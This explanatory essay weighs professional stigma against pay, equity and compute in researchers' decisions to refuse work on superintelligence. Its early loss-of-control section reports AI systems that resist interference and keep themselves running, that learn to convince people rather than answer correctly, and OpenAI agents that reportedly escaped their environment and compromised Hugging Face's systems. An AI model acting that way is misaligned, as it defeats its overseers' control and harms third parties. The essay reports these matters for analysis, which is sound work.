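# Pay, company shares and computing power against professional stigma in AI research

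## Refusing to build superintelligence as a career decision

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and several of them want to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some scientists think such a system could escape human control, and some people who share that fear hope professional disapproval will deter researchers from building it. Researchers who refuse, however, stand to lose very high pay, company shares that they keep only if they stay long enough, and computing power that few other employers can match.

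### Frontier companies and loss of control

A frontier company is one that trains the most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on AI transparency, defines the similar legal term "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

Some researchers at these companies work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Others refine the behaviour of trained models, test them for dangerous abilities, or work on alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. The line between advancing AI and making it safe is blurry, which can make it hard to disapprove of one kind of researcher and not the other. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*,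 an essay critical of the companies, argues that alignment methods also help engineers turn models into products.

Many leading companies say they aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition and has more than 71,000 signatures.

The argument that superintelligence could escape control starts from how companies make it. Developers train a model rather than programming its goals directly, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A model may also draw the wrong lesson from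 good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

A coin-chasing agent is harmless. The worry grows with ability because a sufficiently goal-directed agent has reason to acquire resources, keep itself running and resist interference, since these help with almost any goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument. The people in charge would probably catch a system weaker than themselves, but they might not catch a superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible.

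Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch bad behaviour in time. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The grade reflects the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. More evidence came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The incident fell well short of loss of control as defined above, since OpenAI could still pause parts of its development in response.

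People inside the companies hold this fear, whether or not it is correct. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. That is his personal estimate, not the company's. Any theory of professional disapproval has to explain why Hubinger still works there.

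### Stigma, conscience, law and company rules

Stigma is disapproval of a person by colleagues, friends or the public for the work they do. People can disapprove of a technology without stigmatizing those who build it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of a possible moratorium, cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. An engineer can know about that poll and still be untroubled by her work, as long as nobody she knows holds the job against her.

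In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, published an open letter asking researchers who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, expressly passes no judgement on those who stay, and asks them only to reflect honestly on what they want to be part of. He is appealing to private conscience, which does not depend on other people's opinions, whereas a stigma campaign would work on the same people by letting them know what their peers think of them.

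SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers remain free to train more capable models, and the duties fall on them, not on the individuals who take jobs there. An employer's own rules can go further than the law, but management can withdraw them. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt model development if it failed to control the risks, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives': AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026). Management cannot withdraw the disapproval of a researcher's former classmates, which is part of why stigma appeals to people who distrust both legislators and companies.

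AI researchers disapprove of some of their colleagues' work. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% on military surveillance tools, and 6% on military logistics. Of those who opposed the weapons work, fewer than 1% said they would do nothing about it. But respondents risked nothing by saying so on a questionnaire, and the survey asked about weapons, which most people already regard as a special moral case.

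The same attitude may not extend to superintelligence. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that more senior employees are more concerned. If so, a researcher can believe that the work may be catastrophic without losing the respect of colleagues. Fear of a technology may be necessary for a stigma against its builders, but it is clearly not sufficient.

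### Four forms of refusal

Refusal means declining, leaving or withholding work on moral grounds, alone or with others. Its four main forms differ in what the researcher loses and in who finds out.

*Not joining* is the least visible form of refusal. A graduate student turns down an offer, or never applies, and the company hires the next candidate. The student gives up a possible job rather than one they already have, which probably makes the decision easier. But hardly anyone learns of the decision, so it does little to spread the disapproval that may have prompted it.

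*Declining a particular project* means staying employed while refusing some of the work. According to the essay on the harms of technical safety research, managers can tell employees to do research they never signed up for, and the employees must then comply or be fired. That may be about right for a junior researcher, but it is surely too stark for one the company would struggle to replace.

Leaving quietly deprives the company of a trained person and their knowledge of how things work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that research programmes depend on trust and institutional knowledge, and that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the remaining employees. But when someone leaves without stating a reason, colleagues may assume that a competitor paid more.

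*Leaving or protesting in public* makes the reason for refusing known. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a long social media post accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. The post had more than 115 million views within days. Employees can also protest without resigning. Hubinger and Marks backed parts of Coxon's account while keeping their jobs, and in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. Even people worried about AI disagree about how much such statements achieve. In an online discussion, *Safety researchers should take public stance*, one participant supports a global ban or pause. Another doubts that a ban is the best plan, or that the main obstacle to one is public ignorance of what safety researchers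 think.

### The hope, and the price of acting on it

Some people hope that professional disapproval could deter enough skilled people to slow or stop a project to build superintelligence. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* gives a version of this argument that starts with the general public. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across the board.) The essay argues that two centuries of fiction since *Frankenstein* have left most people with a latent distrust of artificial minds, so a backlash only has to draw on that distrust to create moral stigma.

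Professional stigma can stop superintelligence from being built only if several things happen in turn. People whose opinion researchers value must disapprove of the work and show it. Their disapproval must change what researchers do, not just how they feel. The researchers who refuse must be hard to replace, and the work must not simply move to another company. Whether enough skilled people refuse therefore depends on who they are, not just how many. Thirty people who know how to run a large training run might be enough, even if three thousand others would not be.

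A researcher who refuses to build superintelligence can lose pay, shares, research opportunities and standing. How much they lose depends on the best other job they could take. Stigma can reduce the loss of standing, because if colleagues think badly of those who build superintelligence, a researcher who refuses gains some respect, or at least stops losing it. Four things discourage refusal. Pay can compensate for a bad reputation, as it does for night shifts. Shares, or rights to shares, that employees receive as part of their pay tie them to the company for years. Access to compute, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, determines which experiments a researcher can do. Finally, the other jobs available may be poor, particularly for someone who wants to keep doing similar research.

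In an invented case, Hanna is nine months into a job at a frontier AI company. She earns $450,000 a year and holds a grant of shares worth $3.2 million that vests, or becomes hers, over four years. None of the shares vest until her first anniversary, when she receives a quarter of them. The rest follow in equal monthly portions. Two friends from graduate school have grown distant since she took the job, and she partly agrees with them. A university would pay her $160,000 and could give her a small fraction of the computing power she has now.

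If Hanna resigns today, she gives up $3.2 million in shares and about $940,000 in salary over the 39 months left on the grant, or $4.1 million in all, before tax and assuming a constant share price. If she waits three months, the total falls to about $3.3 million, which gives her a strong reason to wait. After the anniversary, each further month brings in about $91,000 more than the university would pay, so she always has a reason to stay another month. These figures leave out the lost compute, which may be what she minds most. If a rival frontier company offered to match her whole package, the financial loss from leaving her employer would almost disappear, but she would still be doing the same kind of work. Someone who objects to building superintelligence anywhere therefore cannot count the best-paid jobs as alternatives.

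Coxon faced a real version of Hanna's choice. Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so staying two more months would have been worth a good deal. Giving up the shares also made his warning more credible because, as Coxon pointed out, he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value.

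### Scarce and wealthy employees

Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, though, which fits a different view of money and refusal, that scarce and wealthy employees are unusually *able* to refuse. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, made the scarcity argument in 2019, when he advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because there were not enough of them to go round. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, defines bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side when the two fail to agree, and to absorb one's own. Skilled AI staff are hard to replace, so their departure hurts their employer, and their high salaries are a sign of this. They may therefore not need to leave, since a credible threat to go gives weight to a complaint from inside. Belfield counts the petition that preceded Google's 2018 decision not to renew a Pentagon AI contract among the results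 of this bargaining power. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) repeats the argument but relies on Belfield for it, so it adds little independent support.

Wealth affects the other half of the definition, the ability to absorb one's own costs. A researcher with several million dollars in vested shares can live without a salary for a long time. Pay intended to secure compliance may therefore make researchers more independent, though people do not always feel as rich as they are. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers, told Axios that clients with a lot of equity still ask surprisingly often what happens if their good fortune changes. Trained researchers may also not remain scarce. Belfield already expected their supply to grow and did not know whether demand would keep pace.

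One way to judge between these views is to look at the physicists who declined weapons work after 1945, since they also had rare skills and a dangerous technology. Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common, but the studies covered by *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mostly concern other matters, such as the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, or the plans for international control that followed. Bengio's letter also discusses something else, the failure of diplomacy at the United Nations in 1946. The physicists' refusals are weak evidence about people in Hanna's position if they could easily get a good university post with a decent laboratory, but much stronger evidence that disapproval or conscience can outweigh material interest if refusing meant giving up money, equipment and standing.

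## How much pay it takes to offset disapproval

The standard theory in labour economics is that workers demand extra pay, called a compensating differential, for jobs with unpleasant or disapproved features, such as danger, night shifts or a bad reputation. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, trace the idea to Adam Smith, who argued in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned exorbitant sums because the public thought the profession discreditable. Smith expected that if the prejudice faded, more people would apply and competition would lower pay.

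### The last person hired

The size of the premium depends on how much the most reluctant person an employer needs to hire minds the disapproval, not on how much people mind on average. An employer who needs ten people hires the ten who mind least and has to pay enough to attract the tenth. If everyone gets the same wage, the other nine earn more than it would have taken to hire them. Economists use the term "sorting" for the way people with the weakest objections end up in the disapproved jobs.

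Suppose 1,000 engineers could do a certain job, and the extra pay they would want for it ranges evenly from nothing to 200%. A company that needs 50 of them can fill its posts by paying 10% extra, while one that needs 500 has to pay 100% extra. If a campaign of disapproval makes the most reluctant half even more reluctant, the smaller company's wage bill does not change, because it would not have hired those engineers anyway. The campaign can raise that company's costs only by reaching engineers who hardly minded the job before.

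Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues ran experimental labour markets in which people did real tasks for firms that differed in how risky they were to work for. The riskier firms had to pay more. But when workers could move between firms, those who minded risk least sorted into the risky ones, and the premium shrank. Strong preferences may affect pay even less than that. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* gives the example of men who want coffee in the break room and women who want tea. If both cost the employer the same, the difference in taste has no effect on the gender pay gap.

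So a pay premium, small or large, is poor evidence of whether people care about disapproval. A frontier company may pay a great deal simply because the skills are scarce, and an engineer with no objection receives the same money.

The theory also treats workers as interchangeable. A company that needs any 50 of 1,000 engineers can avoid the reluctant ones, but one that needs 30 particular specialists has to pay each of them enough to accept.

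### A rule for when to refuse

For a single researcher, a simple rule can set the money against the disapproval. Let cL stand for her lifetime resources if she takes the job, meaning everything she will ever have to spend, including savings. Let cA stand for her lifetime resources if she takes her outside option, the best job she could take instead. S is the stigma attached to the job, M is her private moral objection to it, and R is the value to her of the better research opportunities inside. She refuses when

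S + M > ln(cL/cA) + R

where ln is the natural logarithm. The rule follows from assuming that the satisfaction a person gets from money grows with the logarithm of her resources. Taking the job is then worth ln(cL) + R − S − M to her, refusing is worth ln(cA), and she refuses when the second is larger. An objection of size x is just strong enough to make her give up a share 1 − e^(−x) of what she would otherwise have.

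If we leave research opportunities aside, R is zero. When the job offers six times the resources of her outside option, the logarithm of that ratio is 1.79, and she refuses only if she minds the job enough to give up 83% of the resources it would bring her. When the ratio is 1.2 to 1, the logarithm is 0.18 and she has to give up only 17%. A stigma of 0.3 would be enough to make her refuse in the second case even if she had no private objection. In the first case, it would change her decision only if her private objection were already between 1.49 and 1.79. Stigma therefore has the most effect when the outside option is nearly as good as the job, or when a person has almost decided to refuse anyway.

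The ratio is based on lifetime resources, so comparing annual pay can be misleading. Hanna, the invented researcher with $3.2 million in unvested shares, would receive about $4.7 million over the remaining 39 months of her grant, compared with $520,000 at the university, a ratio of 9 to 1. If she would spend the following 25 years on the university salary in either case, her lifetime totals, before tax and investment returns, would be about $8.7 million and $4.5 million. The ratio then drops to 1.9 and its logarithm to 0.65.

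Existing wealth has an even larger effect. If someone with no savings can earn $10 million inside or $1 million outside, the logarithm is 2.30. If she already has $20 million, she is choosing between totals of $30 million and $21 million, and the logarithm falls to 0.36, even though the difference in pay is still $9 million. If her stigma and moral objection add up to 0.5, she would take the job if she had no savings but refuse it if she had the $20 million. To tempt her as strongly as before, the company would have to raise its offer to $190 million.

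This is the formal version of the argument that money can pay for independence. But many of the people with $20 million from a frontier company agreed to work there, and many people with strong objections never joined. The wealth effect matters most for people whose objections grew after they joined.

### What the logarithm gets wrong

With a logarithm, every doubling of resources adds the same 0.69 to satisfaction, whether a person goes from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $50 million to $100 million. That is hard to believe for the very rich. Economists sometimes use functions in which extra money loses its value faster. For example, if satisfaction is −1/c, with c in millions of dollars, going from $1 million to $10 million adds 0.9 and going from $10 million to $100 million adds only 0.09, while the logarithm gives 2.30 for each step. If the faster decline is more accurate, very large offers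 are worth much less to people who are already rich than the logarithm implies.

The calculation can also err in the other direction, by overstating how much savings weaken an offer. A researcher who plans to give most of her money to charity may be able to do as much good with her thirtieth million as with her first, so her savings would do little to weaken the offer. Some people also measure themselves against their peers by pay, and others still feel insecure when they are rich, as the financial adviser Tara Shulman reported of newly wealthy technology workers. For all these people, the offer's value would fall by less than the calculated drop from 2.30 to 0.36.

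A more serious problem is that, under the rule, enough pay can offset any moral objection. Some people would refuse any amount, and a very large M is a clumsy way to represent them. The rule also treats its terms as independent, although high pay might change what colleagues think of the person who accepts it.

### Pay in disapproved industries

In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), Cornell University economist Robert Frank offered students hypothetical pairs of similar jobs and asked how much extra pay would persuade them to take the one with the less respectable employer. No real pay was at stake, and students who have never turned down real money may overstate how much they would need. Schneider and colleagues also credit Frank with finding higher pay in professions and firms that people considered less socially responsible, but note that the samples were narrow and that other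 features of the jobs could explain the difference.

Their own, broader wage study covered 20 Swiss industries, six of which they expected people to see as immoral. They asked 177 students to rate how moral each industry was, then compared the ratings with wages in the Swiss labour force survey from 2010 to 2016. The comparison used 32,638 observations and controlled for factors such as age, experience, managerial duties and industry size. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8% more.

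Because the authors had picked the industries themselves, they repeated the exercise with 50 industries chosen by research assistants who did not know the study's purpose. The premium was 7.4% with ratings from a new group of students, and 9.1% with ratings from 303 people broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland. The results were similar when they dropped the ratings and compared "sin" industries with the rest, as financial economists do when they study the shares of tobacco, gambling and weapons companies.

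The true premium for disapproval may be smaller than any of these figures. Two of the six industries in the first set, credit granting and monetary intermediation, belong to finance, which probably pays well for reasons unrelated to its reputation. The second set, five industries that the assistants expected people to find immoral, included meat and poultry processing and produced lower estimates.

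Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, studied pay at employers that people approve of. They asked 300 people online to rate the environmental sustainability of 95 sectors, and matched the ratings to the records of male private-sector workers in Sweden from 2001 to 2017. The Swedish army had tested most of these men's abilities at enlistment. Among men of similar ability, in the same occupation, year and municipality, those in the most sustainable fifth of sectors earned about 8% less. The gap was 9.8% for IT specialists and 12.3% for executives.

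The pay gap is only about 5% among men who moved between the two kinds of sector, compared with nearly 10% among men who stayed in one kind. The stayers may care more about the environment, and they may also differ in some way that the enlistment tests missed. Easier jobs do not seem to explain the gap, because full-time workers in sustainable sectors were less likely to work short weeks, and their pay never caught up later in their careers.

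In their test that comes closest to measuring stigma, Krueger and colleagues tracked how pay changed when a firm's reputation got worse, using an index of negative news about its environmental, social and governance record. Earnings were about 1.5% higher in years when the index rose, or 1.9% when they followed the same workers over time. Even that may overstate the pay needed to offset disapproval, since firms in trouble may pay bonuses for extra work or to stop people leaving. The effect is small, but most bad news about a company is also much milder than an accusation of endangering everyone alive.

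Experiments with short online jobs have produced larger estimates. In a study by Vanessa Burbano, workers asked for 44% less pay for the same position after learning about the employer's social responsibility, according to Columbia Business School. Accepting lower pay is easier for a brief task than for a career.

### Harmful work in the laboratory

Wage records cannot show whether disapproval raises pay, because weapons factories and schools differ in many other ways. Schneider and colleagues therefore set up two experimental labour markets in which only the morality of the job changed.

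In the first, 240 participants began with a game in which they could earn more by lying about the roll of a die, though lying could harm another person and reduce a donation to UNICEF. The study classed the 27.5% who lied to earn more, and never lied in a way that reduced their own earnings, as less concerned with morality. Participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for jobs advising a client who had to choose among ten options. In the neutral version, the adviser recommended one of the nine good options. In the immoral version, the adviser had to recommend the one bad option and claim it was the best. This would cost the client money and cost UNICEF the price of treating a child for malaria.

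Wages for the neutral job settled near 2.90 Swiss francs. Wages for the dishonest job averaged 2.58 francs more, and the difference grew over the rounds, even though participants who did not offer to do it could see others earning good money. The less concerned participants offered to do the dishonest job more often than the more concerned, 91% of the time compared with 62%. In the neutral version, almost everyone offered to work.

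These refusals could have been meant to prevent harm, since a job that nobody took did no damage. The second experiment, with 354 participants, removed that reason by always filling four jobs, with computer-simulated workers if necessary. The harmful job involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, but whoever took it could pay a small sum to reduce the amount moved. Someone who cared only about results should therefore have taken the job and reduced the harm. Instead, the more concerned participants stayed out of the market about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for the less concerned. The harmful job paid around half a franc more than a beneficial or neutral one.

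This bears on two common reasons for joining a frontier company: that someone else would do the work anyway, and that a careful person can make it safer from inside. Some participants refused harmful work even though the experiment made both true. Those who accepted it took the costly step of doing some good 17 percentage points more often than people hired for the beneficial job, so they were not simply callous. This seems to be partly because they were better paid.

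The experiments are better evidence about conscience than about stigma. Participants could see who had taken the dishonest work, because each person's employment was shown on screen next to a photograph. But in a separate study with the same pool of volunteers, participants recognised one another only about 1% of the time. Disapproval from strangers in a laboratory is a weak substitute for that of a former supervisor or a close friend.

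### Scientists who give up pay for science

The term R in the refusal rule has its own literature, because scientists often accept less money for jobs that let them do the research they want. This trade-off is hard to see because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern addressed this problem by comparing job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist. Offers with more room for science paid less, even among jobs outside universities. The result depended on comparing offers to the same person.

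Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach questioned how well that average describes individual scientists. For *The Price of Silence*, they asked 1,400 junior life scientists how much more an industry job would have to pay if it restricted publishing. Answers ranged from nothing to a large premium. Those who saw publications mainly as a way to get ahead in the labour market asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists asked for more.

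Stern's biologists faced a trade-off between money and science, but a frontier company may offer both higher pay and far more computing power for research. R is then positive, which makes the job harder to refuse. If the company also restricts what its researchers may publish, R shrinks, and it could turn negative for a scientist who cares a great deal about publishing. Researchers may well differ as much over stigma as they do over publishing, and an average price for either would then poorly predict any one researcher's choice.

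### From ordinary wages to millions

No one in these studies had to choose between a clear conscience and several million dollars, and the laboratory results are the hardest to apply to that choice. The more concerned participants often refused the dishonest job when they could have asked for up to 50 francs a round. That is many times the normal wage of 2.90, but it comes to only 750 francs over all 15 rounds. For someone with lifetime resources of 2 million francs, an objection of 0.0004 would be enough to turn that down. People probably do not weigh a laboratory session against their lifetime resources, which is another reason not to use a refusal there to predict a career decision.

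The wage studies involve real careers, and their estimates are small. The largest of the main Swiss estimates, a premium of 14.8%, corresponds to 0.14 in the refusal rule, and the Swedish gap of 8% corresponds to about the same or less. A pay ratio of 6 to 1 corresponds to 1.79, about thirteen times the Swiss figure. People might see building superintelligence as several standard deviations worse than an average industry, but it would have to be about thirteen standard deviations worse to offset that pay ratio.

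The pay needed to offset disapproval also depends on whether the objection grows with the pay on offer. The logarithm implies that it does, so someone who would give up 15% of a small income to avoid a job would also give up 15% of a large one. The model that Schneider and colleagues use for their experiments subtracts the objection from the wage as a fixed amount, so a high enough salary always outweighs it. The Swedish data look closer to the fixed amount. The gap is 16.3% at the 5th percentile of wages and only 3.3% at the 95th, so the discount in kronor rises much more slowly than pay, if it rises at all. Some evidence points the other way, since executives gave up 12.3%, and Krueger and colleagues reported a larger gap for high-skilled workers in a 2021 draft.

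The Swedish data also don't support the idea that wealth makes people more willing to give up money for their principles. The gap was largest, at 9.3%, among the least wealthy fifth of workers, although the pattern disappeared when the researchers followed the same people over time. This counts only a little against the $20 million example, because nine in ten of the men had net wealth below about 1.4 million kronor, far too little to stop working for good.

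For Hanna, it hardly matters whether the objection is fixed or proportional. Suppose she minds her work about as much as the Swiss premium of 14.8% implies. If her objection is proportional, any frontier job that pays more than about $184,000 beats the university's $160,000, and her frontier job is worth more than $1.4 million a year over the 39 months left on her grant. If her objection is a fixed sum, the company job comes out even further ahead. To give up that much pay, she would have to mind the work far more than the last person hired by a weapons or tobacco company does, or already have enough money that the difference doesn't matter much to her. Wage data cannot show how many researchers mind that much, because people with such strong objections never appear on the payroll.

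## Salaries, bonuses and hiring offers

How much a researcher gives up by turning down a job at a frontier company depends on what the company pays. The best-known figures come from offers that Meta made to a small number of people in 2025. Most employees of frontier companies earn far less, though still several times what a university would pay them.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, tried to catch up with OpenAI and Google by hiring their researchers. He invited candidates to his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe, and announced a new division for them, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The top packages reached $300 million over four years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which cites WIRED, and some offers exceeded $100 million for the first year.

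Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in June that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, plus more than that in annual pay. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that $100 million was the total compensation for some new hires, not a signing bonus, and that only a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium. A Meta spokesperson, Andy Stone, called reports of $300 million packages false and said the company's pay had been "misrepresented all over the place".

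Altman's version is hard to reconcile even with WIRED's. A $100 million signing bonus and more than $100 million a year would come to over $500 million in four years, well above the highest package WIRED reported. Altman also had a motive to overstate the offers, because his company looks good if its staff turn down huge sums, while Meta had a motive to understate them, because its thousands of existing engineers might ask why they earn so much less.

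Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, accepted a package from Meta worth $200 million over several years. Apple paid nobody that much except its chief executive. Meta also hired at least ten people from OpenAI, but offered none of them $300 million.

The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Shibu (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Reportedly Made One Person a $1.5 Billion Job Offer*, puts it at up to $1.5 billion over at least six years and says he turned it down. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later for undisclosed pay, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. In September 2026 he told colleagues he was leaving Meta.

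The offers also raised pay for people who did not receive them. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was "recalibrating" compensation, and in August 2025 some employees received bonuses worth millions.

### What a headline figure contains

The $1.5 billion figure depended on the highest possible bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's share price. Meta's recruits typically received a signing bonus, a salary and shares. The shares often depended on performance and could take more than the usual four years to vest. Some contracts in the industry let the employer reclaim part of a signing bonus from someone who leaves early.

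Suppose an engineer is offered a $4 million signing bonus, a salary of $500,000 a year for four years, shares worth $24 million at today's price, and up to $6 million in bonuses for meeting targets. The offer is worth up to $36 million at today's share price, but a newspaper reports it as worth up to $60 million by assuming that the share price doubles.

If the price stays flat and she earns half of the performance bonuses, she receives $33 million. If she leaves after a year with a quarter of the shares and no performance bonus, she receives $10.5 million, and may have to return some of it. For someone with no other money, the difference between $60 million and $33 million changes the logarithm in the refusal rule by 0.60, about four times the 0.14 for the Swiss wage premium in disapproved industries. So her optimism about the shares and bonuses could easily affect her decision more than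 an ordinary amount of stigma would.

### What most employees earn

Company-wide figures are less dramatic but more reliable. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. That is about six times the inflation-adjusted average at Google when it went public in the early 2000s. OpenAI's total stock-based pay equaled 46% of its revenue.

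Salaries are a much smaller part of total pay than stock. OpenAI's job advertisements in early 2026 typically offered more than $200,000 a year for many roles, plus equity. An employee with a $200,000 salary and the average amount of stock would receive only about an eighth of her pay as salary, so posted salaries greatly understate how much money someone gives up by refusing one of these jobs.

Anthropic published its staff costs when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates from the amended filing that the average employee cost $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year. The company had around 5,300 employees. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) relays Business Insider's reading of the filing, in which $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion was stock and the rest covered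 salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. These figures fit the filing's personnel cost of $3.15 billion for the first half of the year, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Adding the third quarter gives roughly the $4.8 billion that 杨 reports for all nine months.

None of these figures measures researchers' pay specifically. The averages include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, who probably earn less than researchers, and a few very large packages can raise an average considerably. If one person in a company of 100 receives $50 million and the other 99 receive $600,000 each, the average is about $1.1 million, almost twice what each of the 99 receives.

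The Anthropic figure also includes payroll taxes and benefits, which employees cannot spend. But it may greatly understate what the stock turned out to be worth. Accountants generally value a share grant on the day the company makes it and spread the cost over the years the employee takes to earn it. If the share price then rises tenfold, the employee gets the gain but the recorded cost stays the same.

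Tim Tully, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune in 2025 that research scientists at a start-up in its fourth major funding round could receive stock grants of $2 million to $4 million. If such a grant vests over four years, it adds $500,000 to $1 million a year to a salary. Together with the company averages, this suggests that an established researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic probably earns between $1 million and $2 million a year, mostly in shares, with a wide spread on either side. Hanna, the invented researcher with $3.2 million in unvested shares, would earn $1.25 million a year, which is fairly typical.

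### Pay in China

Chinese companies are also bidding for researchers. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article from the financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes several levels of pay in 2026, based on interviews with headhunters, recruiters and researchers. The dollar figures below use an exchange rate of about seven yuan to the dollar.

| Group | Size | Pay in yuan | Pay in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
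| Leading model researchers | A few per company | Up to 100 million or more a year | $14 million or more |
| Well-known specialists | 10 to 20 per large company | Over 10 million a year | Over $1.4 million |
| Top new graduates | Dozens per company | 5 million or more a year | $700,000 or more |
| Ordinary AI researchers | The largest group | 2 to 3 million a year | $290,000 to $430,000 |
| Doctoral interns in core areas | Not given | 5,000 to 6,000 a day | $710 to $860 a day |

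These numbers are less reliable than the American company averages because they come from interviews rather than company accounts. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on the business site Huxiu, gives similar figures for new graduates but warns that no company has confirmed them. A Chinese package can mix several kinds of pay. One doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said his 6 million yuan included company options, a separate class of shares linked to its Doubao AI business, and a bonus.

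Even so, it seems clear that pay in China is rising. One researcher at a large company said that ordinary researchers now expect at least 2 million yuan a year, up from 1 million the year before. Doctoral interns can earn in two days what they averaged in a month two years ago. Ordinary Chinese researchers still appear to earn much less than American ones, but a campaign of disapproval in China would also have to compete with fast-rising pay.

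### Why employers pay so much

A single training experiment on a very large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing power, sometimes more than 100 million. If the team chooses the wrong data or method, it may have to start again, so someone who spots the mistake beforehand can save more than the combined annual pay of several researchers.

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times its spending on staff. A researcher who found a way to cut that bill by 1% would save about $89 million in six months, about what 70 average employees cost in a year. Few people will ever manage this, but an employer can justify a large offer without being very confident that the person will.

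Much of the knowledge needed to train a model exists only in people's heads. Researchers speak of a training "recipe", which covers model size, the mix of data, the order of training and many small tricks learned from failed attempts. Patents and papers rarely record all of it, so a company can close a gap with a competitor by hiring someone who learned it elsewhere. ByteDance is said to have paid more than 10 million yuan in 2024 to hire Zhou Chang, who had worked on models for text and images at Alibaba, and to have soon made rapid progress in that area. One headhunter estimated that 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining.

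The same hire deprives a competitor of the knowledge, or at least of the person best able to use it. 宁 argues that companies base their offers on how much they would lose if a rival had the person, and that pay therefore reflects the position someone occupies more than their ability. Some employers seem to value the rival's loss for its own sake. An employee of one large Chinese company told reporters that the company had identified a competitor's ten most important people and tried to hire each of them. If they wouldn't come, it encouraged them to start their own companies and offered to help find investors.

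Employers therefore have a lot of room to offset stigma with pay. Under the refusal rule, a company can cancel out an increase of 0.3 in a researcher's objection by raising the lifetime resources she would have by 35%. If she would have $20 million, that is an extra $7 million, which is not much to a company that expects her to save it $89 million. If disapproval drove away half of the people who can lead a large training run, companies would presumably bid even more for the other half.

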